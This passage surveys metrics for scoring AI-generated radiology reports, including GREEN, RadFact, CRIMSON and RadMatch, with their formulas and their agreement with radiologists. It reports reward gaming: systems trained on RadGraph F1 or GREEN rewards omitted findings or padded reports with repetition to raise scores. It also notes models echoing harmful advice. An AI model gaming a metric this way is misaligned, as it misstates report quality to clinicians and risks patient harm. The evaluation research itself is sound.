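RadGraph F1 was the worst of the four rewards, even when it was also the evaluation metric. One reason may be that Gundersen and colleagues trained with a "complete" version of the metric but reported a "partial" one. The drop in length suggests another reason, which is that a system can raise its precision by mentioning only the few findings it is most likely to get right, even if it leaves out others that a doctor needs. Using the newer extractor, RadGraph-XL, did not prevent this.

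Guo and colleagues chose BLEU-4 as their reward instead. Training repeatedly collapsed when they rewarded CheXpert F1, and rewarding RadGraph F1 gave worse results on other measures. They also found that, before reinforcement learning, BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 agreed 76% of the time on whether a draft was better or worse than the average of four drafts for the same image.

This is less surprising than BLEU's failures on planted errors suggest. The four drafts came from one system that had already learned the archive's style, so differences in wording were more likely to reflect differences in fact. A reward also only needs to be right often enough to improve the system on average. But BLEU-4 and the clinical labels did not agree in the remaining 24% of cases, and a hospital that relied on BLEU-4 to check individual drafts could not tell which cases those were.

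## GREEN and error counting by a language model

RadGraph F1 and CheXbert reduce each report to fixed kinds of facts before comparing them. A large language model can instead compare the two texts directly and list the mistakes, much as the radiologists did for ReXVal. GREEN (Generative Radiology Report Evaluation and Error Notation) works this way.

### How GREEN's judge learned to find errors

Commercial language models could already list errors in 2024, but a hospital usually needs approval, and has to remove patients' details, before it sends reports to an outside company. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, therefore trained a smaller model that a hospital can run on its own computers. They assembled 100,000 pairs of reports from six public chest X-ray collections, using five kinds of candidate for 20,000 pairs each:

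- a randomly chosen report
- the reference with some sentences removed and the rest shuffled
- a report that a trained system generated from the image
- the most similar other report according to BERTScore
- the reference with changes to the presence, size, severity or location of findings

GPT-4 then compared each pair, giving an explanation, a list of the matching findings, and separate counts of significant and insignificant errors in the six ReXVal categories. The team trained several open models to reproduce these answers and chose a version of LLaMA-2 with about 7 billion parameters, which they had first trained further on medical text. On 10,000 held-out pairs, which had an average of 3.1 significant errors each, the model's count of these errors differed from GPT-4's by 0.70 on average.

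GPT-4, rather than radiologists, labelled the training pairs, so the judge learned GPT-4's standard for a significant error. The prompt also contradicted itself by limiting the evaluation to findings that appear in both reports, although two of the six error categories cover findings that appear in only one. GREEN does list missing and invented findings, so GPT-4 evidently did not follow that instruction literally, but the contradiction may have made the labels less consistent.

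### From error counts to a score

A short program extracts the counts from the judge's answer and computes:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If no findings match, the score is 0. Insignificant errors have no effect.

In an example from the training data, the reference describes faint infiltrates (cloudy areas) in the "upper middle right field" of the lung. It also mentions a doubtful area behind the heart that suggests infection, clear spaces at the edges of the diaphragm, and no other notable findings. The candidate places the infiltrates in the "upper dorsal right field". GPT-4 counted one significant location error and three matched findings, so the score is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. One of the three matches is "No other notable findings", which counts as much as the possible infection. The candidate also calls the infiltrates "subpleural" instead of "faint",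 but GPT-4 did not list that change.

GREEN should do well on the earlier sentence about the heart and the pneumothorax. If a candidate drops "no", an accurate judge would count one match and one false finding, for a score of 0.5. The full rewording, "cardiac silhouette within normal limits without pneumothorax", matches both findings and scores 1. BLEU and RadGraph F1 rank these two candidates in the opposite order.

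In a longer report, however, a dangerous error lowers the score only slightly. A false pneumothorax alongside 19 matched findings gives 19/20, or 0.95, as does any other single error that the judge classifies as significant. The score also depends on how the radiologist divided up the normal findings. In the earlier example of a missed scar, the score of 0.833 fits five matches and one error. When the reference listed the normal findings in condensed form, the judge apparently found no match, and the score fell to 0.

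### Agreement with radiologists

Ostmeier and colleagues first compared GREEN with the radiologists' total error counts on the 200 ReXVal reports. Positive values of Kendall's tau mean agreement.

| Measure | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.61 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 |
| GREEN's count of all errors | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's count of all errors | 0.79 |
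| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 |

The GREEN score is only slightly ahead of RadCliQ-v1, and its 95% confidence interval (0.56 to 0.69) overlaps with ROUGE-L's. The paper states that GREEN significantly outperforms RadGraph F1, but it gives RadGraph F1 a tau of 0.47 in the text and 0.57 in the table. The judge's raw error count does much better than the score, partly because the radiologists also counted all errors, while the score ignores insignificant errors and depends on the number of matches. The result is therefore better evidence for the judge's list of errors than for the score's formula.

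ReXVal is also an easy test for any metric that correlates with length. Corbière and colleagues found that the candidate's word count alone reached a tau of 0.59 on ReXVal, compared with 0.62 for GREEN in their own run. On the 624 system-generated reports that Xu and colleagues collected, word count reached 0.24 and GREEN 0.19.

GREEN is less reliable at counting the errors in a single report. Its count of significant errors differed from an individual radiologist's by an average of 1.02, while the radiologists differed from each other by 0.83. Both differences are large, since the radiologists counted only 1.17 significant errors per report on average. GREEN was weakest on location errors, which include confusing left and right. This was the only category in which its counts were further from the average radiologist's than those of GPT-4 and all six radiologists.

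In the second test, two radiologists each chose the better of two generated reports for 100 X-rays, and Ostmeier and colleagues dropped the cases where the radiologists disagreed. GREEN gave the preferred report the higher score 62% of the time, but the confidence interval runs from 49% to 75%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. When asked directly which report was better, GPT-4 agreed with the radiologists only 23% of the time. It was allowed to call the reports equal, which may explain why it agreed less often than chance. Applying the GREEN formula to GPT-4's error counts raised its agreement to 68%.

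The judge needs more training for scans other than chest X-rays. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports with an average of 9.19 significant errors, its count was off by 5.31. Training on another 50,000 pairs from various kinds of scan reduced this to 3.12.

### Other ways to use a language model

RadFact doesn't use error categories. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with a report-generation system of the same name. A language model, Llama 3 70B, gets ten worked examples and decides whether each sentence in the candidate report is supported by the reference report, and vice versa. Precision is the share of the candidate's sentences that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's sentences that the candidate supports. If the candidate shortens "left upper lobe nodule" to "pulmonary nodule", precision should stay perfect, because the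 reference does mention a lung nodule. Recall should fall, because the candidate omits the location. On MIMIC-CXR, the references supported only 52.9% of MAIRA-2's sentences. This is easier to interpret than a BLEU score, but a developer can't tell from it whether the other 47.1% were dangerous or trivial.

CheXprompt counts errors by prompting GPT-4, without training a new model. Ostmeier and colleagues tested what appears to be an earlier version, called G-Rad, which reached a tau of 0.76 on ReXVal, close to GREEN's 0.79. Prompting makes the criteria easy to change, but GPT-4 took up to 22 seconds per report, while GREEN took about one second when it processed several reports together. Newer open models can count errors without relying on an outside company. Corbière and colleagues used a single prompt to ask Gemma 4 31B for the number of significant errors. The model runs on two consumer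 graphics cards and reached 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on Xu and colleagues' reports, where GREEN reached 0.19.

FineRadScore, which the ReXrank competition used for its ranking, corrects the candidate line by line instead of counting errors. For the false pneumothorax, the correction would restore "no" and should get a high severity grade. A radiologist can check a proposed correction more easily than an error count, and the severity grades are finer than GREEN's two categories, significant and insignificant.

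### Catching errors and accepting rewordings

A judge that marks every difference as significant will never miss a dangerous error, so a fair test also needs harmless differences. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite radiology reports, changing one aspect at a time, such as location, negation or size. Clinicians checked all 400 pairs, half with a significant error and half with a harmless change. The table gives average scores out of 100.

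| Metric | Significant error | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

Most metrics scored the dangerous reports higher than the harmless ones. GREEN gave both groups almost the same score, and the CheXbert F1 scores differed by less than three points. But the two groups also differ in length. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors and often removed it from the harmless pairs, so that general similarity would not raise the scores. A harmless change therefore makes up a larger share of the text, which lowers its overlap score.

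The difference in length also affects GREEN. Its average for significant errors in negation was 80.6, about what the formula gives if the judge catches one error and matches four other findings. A harmless pair may contain only one finding, so a single false alarm lowers the score to 0. The judge may therefore be better at telling the groups apart than GREEN's average scores suggest.

Li and colleagues also made increasingly serious changes to four reports. Every metric, including GREEN, scored reports with one significant error higher than reports with clinically negligible inaccuracies, and scored reports that contradicted themselves higher than reports with several significant errors. GREEN's formula makes the second result likely, because a contradiction may count as only one error. The judge may not count it at all, since none of the six categories covers contradictions.

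Lu and colleagues used the same 400 pairs in the test where they found that BLEU favoured reports with significant errors. They set cut-offs for the other scoring metrics in the same way, and also prompted eight language models to list the differences between the reports in each pair and grade each difference. They counted a model as flagging a pair if it graded any difference as significant.

| Metric or judge | Significant errors flagged | Harmless changes accepted |
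|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| RadFact | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| FineRadScore | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| LingShu-32B | 99.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 100.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 49.0% | 9.0% |

Most of the prompted models caught nearly every significant error but also rejected many harmless changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only one to do well on both. MedGemma-4B, the smallest, failed on both, and so did GREEN. RadFact and FineRadScore, which ran on GPT-5.1 here, were more tolerant than GPT-5.1 with the plain prompt. But their cut-offs were tuned on the same 400 pairs, an advantage the prompted models did not have.

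The test itself may cause some of the apparent intolerance. Under the rule as written, a model that reports no differences in a harmless pair gets no credit, because it has to list at least one and grade it insignificant. Some of the labels are also debatable. One change labeled harmless turns "a possible infiltrate" into one "likely present", which might affect whether a doctor prescribes antibiotics.

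A prompt that improves one model's grading can make another's much worse. Lu and colleagues tried having the models list the differences first and grade them in a separate step. GPT-5.1 then accepted 69.5% of harmless changes, up from 42.5%, and still flagged 95% of the errors. But acceptance of harmless changes fell from 84% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 64% to 5.5% for LingShu-32B.

Training helped more consistently. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to create 4,000 pairs and trained MedGemma-4B on them. With the one-step prompt, the trained model flagged 75.5% of significant errors and accepted 80% of harmless changes. LingShu-32B had a higher average with the same prompt (81.8% against 77.8%) but was less balanced, although the paper describes its trained metric as surpassing medical models with 32 billion parameters. The trained model's test results may also be somewhat too high,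 because Claude derived the instructions for making the training pairs from the test pairs, though the team forbade it to copy or paraphrase the test pairs.

### How repetition raises GREEN

GREEN has to be more reliable when a system is trained to maximize it than when it only scores finished reports. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had the CheXagent system write four drafts for each of 80,000 examples. They used GREEN to score the drafts against the radiologist's report, which required no new work from radiologists, and kept the best and worst of each four. They trained CheXagent on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred draft more likely relative to the rejected one.

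With the DPO settings that gave the highest GREEN score, the average report grew from 55.8 to 140.2 words, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4. Most of the added text repeated or paraphrased earlier statements. The preferred drafts were only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones, so training greatly amplified this difference.

Under this formula, repeating findings can raise a report's GREEN score. Suppose a report has two correct findings, one false finding and one omission. Its score is 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.50. If the system repeats both correct findings and the judge counts them again, the score rises to 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. Repeating the whole report also raises the score, to 4 / (4 + 3), or 0.57, because the correct and false findings count twice but the omission still counts once.

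Corbière and colleagues confirmed this on the ReXVal candidates, where repeating each one in full raised its GREEN score by an average of 0.08. Adding new statements did not help. Five generic normal statements lowered the score by 0.06, and three tentative abnormal ones lowered it by 0.32.

Hein and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was a length-controlled version of the metric:

LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(candidate length / reference length, 1)

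Under LC-GREEN, a report with a GREEN score of 0.60 that is twice as long as its reference gets 0.30. The team lacked the computing power to choose the drafts again with LC-GREEN, so they used it only to select training settings. This reduced the average length under DPO to 68.7 words, and GREEN still rose from 0.249 to 0.325 on the test reports. However, LC-GREEN also penalises an accurate, detailed report when the radiologist wrote a terse one.

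As another remedy, the team added a length penalty to training. The penalty did little alone, since reports still grew to an average of 111.5 words when the team chose the settings by ordinary GREEN. Reports averaged 53.5 words when the team used LC-GREEN to choose the settings instead.

The third was to choose the drafts with BERTScore instead of GREEN. Longer reports then no longer tended to score higher, although at least one report still stated twice that there was no pneumothorax. DPO also raised CheXbert F1, averaged over several versions, from 47.9 to 53.7 with BERTScore, but only to 51.4 with GREEN. BERTScore's advantage is surprising because its score barely changes when a "no" is missing, but the explanation may be the same as for BLEU-4 in Guo and colleagues' training, where the drafts also came from a single system.

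The advantage did not carry over to CheXagent-2, a stronger system, where GREEN gave 56.4 and BERTScore 55.0, about the same as before training. Its reports grew from 46.8 to 60.9 words under GREEN, but they had been shorter than the radiologists', so some of this growth may have been useful. A radiologist also reviewed the reports for three X-rays, and GREEN seemed the better metric, but three cases are too few to settle the question.

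A metric that counts only errors gives no credit for repeated matches. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the ReXVal candidates, the count from their own metric, RadMatch, rose by only 0.02 errors per report.

### Explanations, model versions and unchecked answers

The main advantage of using a language model is that nobody has to list every synonym or form of negation in advance. This probably explains why GREEN scored accurate rewordings of CT reports above versions with false details, while BERTScore and RadGraph F1 did the reverse. A language model can also generate explanations for its penalties. GREEN groups similar explanations across a test set and selects a typical one for each error category. In one example, this summary showed that a system often falsely reported a small right pleural effusion, which a developer could not have learned from an average score.

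Metrics that use a language model don't always give the same report the same score. GREEN does, because its model is fixed and always chooses the most likely next token. But when Corbière and colleagues ran Baharoon and colleagues' metric, CRIMSON, five times with GPT-5.2, only 62% of the ReXVal reports and 19% of a set of CT reports got the same score every time. Most of the changes were small and would hardly affect a ranking of systems. But for at least one report in each set, the score changed by a full point, which matters to anyone using it to check a single draft.

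Changing the language model that counts errors can also make a system appear to improve. RadMatch agreed equally well with radiologists on ReXVal using GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.2 (tau of 0.79 for both), but it found 1.62 errors per report with GPT-4.1 and 1.40 with GPT-5.2. A developer who switched models between two tests could therefore see errors fall by 14% without improving the system. Researchers need to name the exact model when they publish scores, and an open model has the advantage that a company can't withdraw or alter it.

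Corbière and colleagues also object that metrics such as GREEN rely on a single pass over both reports, with no check that each penalty corresponds to a real difference or that the list of penalties is complete. In the training example with the infiltrates, GPT-4's explanation of the location error is clear and correct, but it omits the change from "faint" to "subpleural", so a reader could miss it.

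## CRIMSON and weights for clinical severity

GREEN gives every significant error the same weight. CRIMSON, which Baharoon and colleagues released in March 2026, gives more weight to errors about more urgent findings.

### Four grades of finding

GPT-5.2 compares the two reports and lists the abnormal findings in each. It leaves out normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they record, so a candidate report is not penalized for omitting a pertinent negative. Each abnormal finding gets one of four grades.

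| Grade | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, consolidation, moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib at the base of the neck, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Wear of the spine, winding aorta |

The grade also depends on the patient's age and the indication, if the model has them. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is normal at 75, so it gets a weight of 0. At 25 it is unusual enough that it may need investigation, which would raise the weight to 0.5. Developers have to check that the model receives these details. Corbière and colleagues found that the version of CRIMSON in the RadEval software did not pass them on, so they had to supply them separately.

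CRIMSON also penalises mistakes in describing a finding that both reports mention. These attribute errors are of eight kinds: location or side, severity or extent, appearance, measurement, certainty, comparison with earlier scans, reading too little into a finding, and reading too much into it. The penalty is 0.5 if the error could change the patient's treatment, such as naming the wrong lung, and 0 if it could not, such as writing "apical" for "lateral" within the same lobe. A measurement error counts only if it exceeds 2 mm for a nodule under 6 mm, or 4 mm for a larger one.

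Under these rules, the penalty for a wrong detail doesn't depend on how wrong it is. Recording a 5 mm nodule as 5 cm gets the same penalty as recording it as 8 mm, unless the model also lists a second error, such as overinterpretation.

### From weights to a score

A finding that both reports mention earns credit equal to its weight, minus a reduction for attribute errors. With w for the finding's weight and e for the sum of its attribute penalties:

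credit = w × w / (w + e)

raw score = (total credit - total weight of false findings) / total weight of the reference's findings

Missing findings need no separate penalty, because they earn no credit but still count in the denominator. A perfect report scores 1. If the raw score is negative, a second formula keeps the result above -1. With A for the amount by which the weight of the false findings exceeds the credit:

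score = -A / (1 + A)

The second formula also applies when the reference contains no abnormal findings and the candidate adds a false one. If a candidate drops "no" from "the heart is normal in size and there is no pneumothorax", and the model grades the false pneumothorax as urgent, A is 1 and the score is -0.5, while the correct rewording scores 1.

A normal template scores 0 whenever the reference has an abnormality that carries weight. Baharoon and colleagues chose this baseline because, in their view, radiologists start from such a template and add what is abnormal. A draft that scores below 0 would therefore probably take more work to correct than the template. When Corbière and colleagues ran CRIMSON on the 624 system-generated reports that Xu and colleagues had collected, the average was -0.025. That is slightly below the 0 that the template would average if every patient had an abnormality,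 and the template would average more if some were healthy, because it scores 1 for healthy patients.

The zero point relies on the debatable assumption that an invented finding does as much harm as a correct finding of the same grade does good. Corbière and colleagues tested how much a similar assumption matters in their own metric, RadMatch. They compared 41 sets of CT reports from various systems with a normal template, and varied the weight of a false claim relative to a missed finding. When a false claim counted a quarter as much as a miss, 13 of the 41 sets beat the template. Only two did with equal weights, and one did when a false claim counted double.

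### Four reports with one error each

Suppose the reference describes a pneumothorax (weight 1) and a nodule (weight 0.5), for a total weight of 1.5. Four candidates each make one error.

| Error | Credit | Weight of false findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the pneumothorax | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Misses the nodule | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Adds a false consolidation | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side | 1.17 | 0 | 0.78 |

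In the last row, the pneumothorax contributes 1 × 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and the nodule adds 0.5. An unweighted count gives all four candidates one significant error, so a missed pneumothorax counts the same as a missed nodule. CRIMSON scores the two differently, and the size of the difference seems reasonable.

Giving the smallest penalty to an error about the side is harder to justify. Draining the healthy side while the other lung stays collapsed may be worse for the patient than missing the pneumothorax. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that a draft with the right finding and a wrong detail still directs the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. This is a good argument if a radiologist checks every draft against the image, since anyone looking for the pneumothorax will probably see which side it is on, but a poor one if the radiologist is in a hurry and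 signs the draft without checking.

Oddly, the formula also removes a smaller share of the credit for the same mistake when the finding is more dangerous. After a significant attribute error, an urgent finding keeps two thirds of its credit, a nodule keeps half, and a finding that needs no action keeps a third. Raising the attribute penalty from 0.5 to 1 would make the wrong-side pneumothorax lose as much credit as the missed nodule, but no penalty is large enough to make it lose as much as the missed pneumothorax, because the credit never quite reaches zero.

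The score of 0.78 also depends on the model treating the two descriptions as one finding. If the model instead lists a missing pneumothorax on one side and a false one on the other, the credit is 0.5, the false findings weigh 1, and the score falls to -0.33.

### Agreement with radiologists

Baharoon and colleagues first tested CRIMSON on ReXVal, using the radiologists' counts of significant errors. The table gives Kendall's tau for each of the four sets of 50 candidates, where positive values mean agreement. The error counts are the judges' raw counts, with no credit for correct findings.

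| Measure | Best matches by BLEU | Best matches by BERTScore | Best matches by CheXbert | Best matches by RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN score | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| CRIMSON score | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GREEN error count | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CRIMSON error count, unweighted | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CRIMSON error count, weighted | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

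Weighting raised agreement on all four sets, by 0.04 to 0.08. However, counts that ignore degrees of severity can't be used to confirm that a missed pneumothorax should carry twice the weight of a missed nodule. The improvement more likely comes from the lowest weights, 0 and 0.25, which stop trivial differences from counting as full errors. A rule that counted urgent and actionable errors as 1 and ignored the rest might do just as well.

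The CRIMSON score, which developers would normally report, did worse than the weighted count and beat the GREEN score on only two of the four sets. Part of the reason may be that reports with more findings offer more chances for error, which favors any count that grows with the number of findings. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added up the findings in both reports without comparing them. This total had a tau of 0.29 with radiologists' total error counts in one dataset and 0.26 in another, where GREEN reached only 0.18. The weighted count also grows with the number of findings, but the CRIMSON score divides by the weight of the reference, which removes some of this advantage.

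CRIMSON passed all 30 hard cases in RadJudge. GREEN came next with 10, and CheXbert and RaTEScore passed eight each. The cases cover ten topics with three cases each, including patient context, normal findings, paraphrases and measurement errors. No other metric passed any of the cases on patient context, but CheXbert, RaTEScore and RadCliQ-v1 each passed two of the three on clinical significance without any severity weights. Since the cases illustrate the principles in CRIMSON's own instructions, its perfect score mainly confirms that GPT-5.2 followed those instructions.

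RadPref, a broader test, has 100 reference reports with two candidates each. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference), listed its errors and graded their severity. For each case, the team compared the difference between the two candidates' ratings with the difference between their metric scores. CRIMSON agreed with the radiologists more closely than any older metric in the test.

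Corbière and colleagues reproduced the result, with a tau of 0.64. But they also got 0.64 from RadMatch's count of all errors, which has no severity weights. CRIMSON did better on another measure of correlation (0.82 against 0.76). They found that every pair in the released data contrasts a report from the MedGemma model with one from a GPT model, whereas the paper describes a wider mix of candidates, including randomly chosen reports. With these pairs, a metric could do fairly well by scoring one kind of model higher because it usually makes fewer mistakes.

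The same team built CRIMSON, RadJudge and RadPref, and ReXVal comes from the same research group, so tests by outsiders are especially useful. Corbière and colleagues have a competing metric, but their results for CRIMSON are mixed. On the 624 system-generated reports, CRIMSON's tau with significant errors was 0.23, about the same as for the candidate's word count. On CT reports with planted errors, it reached 0.35, well above GREEN's 0.16, even though its instructions were written for chest X-rays.

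Lu and colleagues tested a smaller version of CRIMSON, which Baharoon and colleagues had made by training MedGemma on 140,000 pairs of reports labelled by GPT-5. On the 400 pairs that Li and colleagues had built, it flagged 75% of significant errors and accepted 80.5% of harmless changes. The average of these two rates was the highest among the 11 scoring metrics tested, though FineRadScore was only 0.3 points behind. The smaller version was also far more balanced than GREEN, but it still missed a quarter of the significant errors, even with a cut-off tuned on the same pairs.

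### Where the weights come from

A severity weight combines a grade, such as "urgent", with a number. Clinical guidelines can support the grade. Baharoon and colleagues took their limits for nodule measurements from established management practice, and worked with cardiothoracic radiologists to adapt their grades from an earlier dataset of corrected reports. Such guidelines cover how soon a doctor should act, but they don't specify how many missed nodules equal one missed pneumothorax. CRIMSON's numbers halve from one grade to the next, except at the last, and the paper gives no data to support those ratios.

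Huang and colleagues used similar numbers in FineRadScore in 2024. They gave errors 1 point if no action was needed, 2 if the error was actionable but not urgent, 3 if it was urgent and 4 if it was an emergency. An emergency counts twice as much as an actionable error that isn't urgent and four times as much as one that needs no action, the same ratios as in CRIMSON. But FineRadScore's points are just the ranks of the categories, so the agreement gives little support to CRIMSON's weights.

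Even when the weights are agreed, a model can assign an error the wrong grade. When GPT-5.2 and a radiologist found the same error in RadPref, they agreed on its grade 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, but moving from "actionable" to "urgent" doubles the weight. FineRadScore's grade for the worst error in a report also differed from the radiologist's, by an average of 0.84 points in one dataset and 0.62 in another.

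Another option is to attach the risk to the type of error. In *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024) worked with physicians to define 12 types of error and rate the risk of each as low, medium or high. Their metric, CREST (Clinical Risk-weighted Error Score for Text-generation), combines these ratings into a score, and they used the framework to examine three systems on 685 chest X-ray cases. With this approach, physicians need to agree on only a few ratings, and a judge doesn't have to assess the urgency of every finding. But a fixed risk level suits a type only if the errors within it are about equally dangerous, and omissions, for example, can range from a forgotten rib variant to a missed tension pneumothorax.

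*Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies* (2026) derives severity from a taxonomy of diseases. It tests models that classify chest X-rays rather than generate reports, and counts an error as catastrophic if the predicted label is on a different branch of the taxonomy from the correct one. This method doesn't need a panel of experts to judge each error, but distance in the taxonomy is only a rough guide to danger, because two diseases on the same branch may need very different treatment.

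### Harm scales for other medical text

CRIMSON grades how soon a doctor must act, while some studies of other medical text grade what could happen to the patient. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* used a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. An emergency physician scored every error in GPT-4's summaries from 0 (no potential harm) to 7 (possible death). A score of 2 meant possible additional treatment, and 4 meant possible permanent harm.

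Two errors can rank differently by urgency than by harm. A missed lung nodule isn't urgent, so CRIMSON gives it half the weight of a missed pneumothorax. But the nodule may be an early cancer that becomes incurable before anyone looks again, so both errors could score 7 on the harm scale. Grading by the worst possible outcome would give nearly every missed nodule the top score, even though most small nodules are harmless. A better weight would multiply the harm by the chance that it occurs.

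*First, do NOHARM* (2025) used a larger panel to grade language models' advice on 1,100 consultation tasks in which primary care doctors ask specialists for help. Experts made 12,747 judgments, three for each of 4,249 possible actions. The advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A metric that checked only whether the statements in a text were true would have missed most of these errors.

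These scales all record what clinicians expect to happen. The emergency department study changed its scale from actual to potential harm. To base weights on measured harm, researchers would have to follow patients after an error and compare their outcomes with those of similar patients whose reports were correct. This is hardly possible for the worst errors, because they are rare and someone usually corrects them before treatment. The results would also depend on how well a particular hospital catches mistakes. A report that puts a pneumothorax on the wrong side might cause far less measured harm in a hospital where doctors always check the image before inserting a drain than in one where they don't.

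### Rare catastrophic errors

In any weighted sum, enough small errors can equal a large one. Under CRIMSON's weights, missing a tension pneumothorax carries the same penalty as missing four extra ribs. Dividing by the total weight of the reference can even rank the more dangerous of two reports higher. If a patient has a pneumothorax and six actionable findings, the total weight is 4, and a report that misses only the pneumothorax scores 0.75. If another patient's only abnormality is a nodule, a report that misses it scores 0. A hospital that accepted every report above 0.5 would accept the first report and reject the second.

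Steeper weights would help, but only up to a point. If an urgent error counted 100 times as much as an actionable one, a system's average would depend almost entirely on a few reports, and the judge could change a ranking by wrongly flagging a single urgent error. Huang and colleagues also tried scoring each report by its worst error alone. Harmless details then can't reduce the effect of an urgent error, but a report with three urgent errors scores the same as a report with one.

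Averages of human ratings have the same weakness. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated generated notes 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and physicians' notes 4.50, but these averages don't show how many notes were dangerous. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, a study of blood count interpretation, counted low ratings separately. Senior evaluators gave 1,200 ratings to Grok 4's advice on managing patients, and 46 of them (3.8%) were below 3 out of 5, which a median would not show.

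The simplest remedy is to report each level of harm separately. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) did this for 21 models after giving them misleading reasoning from a clinician. GPT-5 at its high setting repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful recommendations, 48.5% of the moderate ones, 37.7% of the severe ones and 25.9% of those that could cause death. A weighted total could have reflected that the model repeated more harmful recommendations less often, but it would have hidden that the model still repeated over a quarter of the potentially fatal ones.

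Splitting the results also leaves fewer errors in each group. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 had the same overall failure rate, 7.6%, but different weaknesses. Gemini failed 6.1% of the evaluations on rare diseases and DeepSeek failed 9.1%. With 66 evaluations per model, that is four failures against six, a difference that could easily be chance. Even a system that makes no catastrophic errors in 300 reports could still have a true rate of about 1%, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none.

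The usual test of a metric would also undervalue a separate count of the worst errors. When Corbière and colleagues counted only errors in their most urgent category, the tau with radiologists' total error counts on ReXVal fell from 0.79 to 0.23. Most reports contain no such error, so they tie at zero and the count can't rank them by their lesser mistakes. A fairer test would measure how many catastrophic errors the metric catches in reports known to contain them.

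## RadMatch and disagreement over which errors matter

CRIMSON leaves normal findings out of its score, so a report can fail to answer the doctor's question without being penalized. RadMatch, which Corbière and colleagues released in September 2026, counts it as an error if a report doesn't say that a disease is absent when the scan was ordered to check for that disease. The team also had radiologists mark the errors in 300 CT reports. The radiologists agreed fairly well on how many errors a report had, but much less on how many were significant.

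### From two reports to a list of errors

RadMatch works in three stages and relies on a language model for most of the work. The usual judge is Gemma 4 31B.

The judge first extracts the normal and abnormal findings from each report separately. "No pleural or pericardial effusion" becomes two findings, while an inflamed bowel and the swelling around it count as one.

RadMatch then matches findings that describe the same abnormality, even if one report lists it as absent or on the other side. A pneumothorax reported on the wrong side therefore counts as one mistake, rather than as an omission plus an invention. "Lungs clear" matches a 4 mm nodule and contradicts it, but "no consolidation" does not match the nodule because it rules out only consolidation.

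The last stage compares each matched pair on ten attributes: status (normal or abnormal), side, change since an earlier scan, measurement, location, extent, grade (such as mild or severe), appearance, diagnosis and certainty. Fixed rules decide status, side and some of the numbers, and the judge assesses the rest. A difference is major if it would change what the doctor does, and otherwise minor. For example, a difference in a lung nodule's size is major if the two sizes fall on opposite sides of 6 mm, where guidelines start to recommend follow-up.

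Each finding also has one of four tiers of significance, adapted from the American College of Radiology's categories of findings that need action.

| Tier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Life-threatening, the doctor must know within minutes | Pneumothorax, acute pulmonary embolism |
| Urgent | Needs attention within hours or days | Abscess, new suspicious mass |
| Notable | Needs follow-up, tests or treatment | 7 mm lung nodule, enlarged heart |
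| Routine | Needs nothing further | Simple cyst, normal liver |

RadMatch's main score is the number of significant errors in a report:

significant errors = significant reference findings missed or contradicted + significant claims unsupported or misstated

"Significant" covers the top three tiers, and minor differences don't count. RadMatch also gives a count of all errors, significant or not.

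In one chest CT example, the system NV-Reason-CT correctly reported pneumonia and fluid around both lungs, but RadMatch counted four significant errors. The system described a feeding tube, an enlarged heart and a widened pulmonary artery that were not in the reference report. It also reported no enlarged lymph nodes, although the reference listed one at 13 mm. The patient was on a breathing tube, so the feeding tube may well have been there and the radiologist may have left it out. RadMatch stores every match and grade, so a radiologist who believes the feeding tube was there can find that penalty and overrule it.

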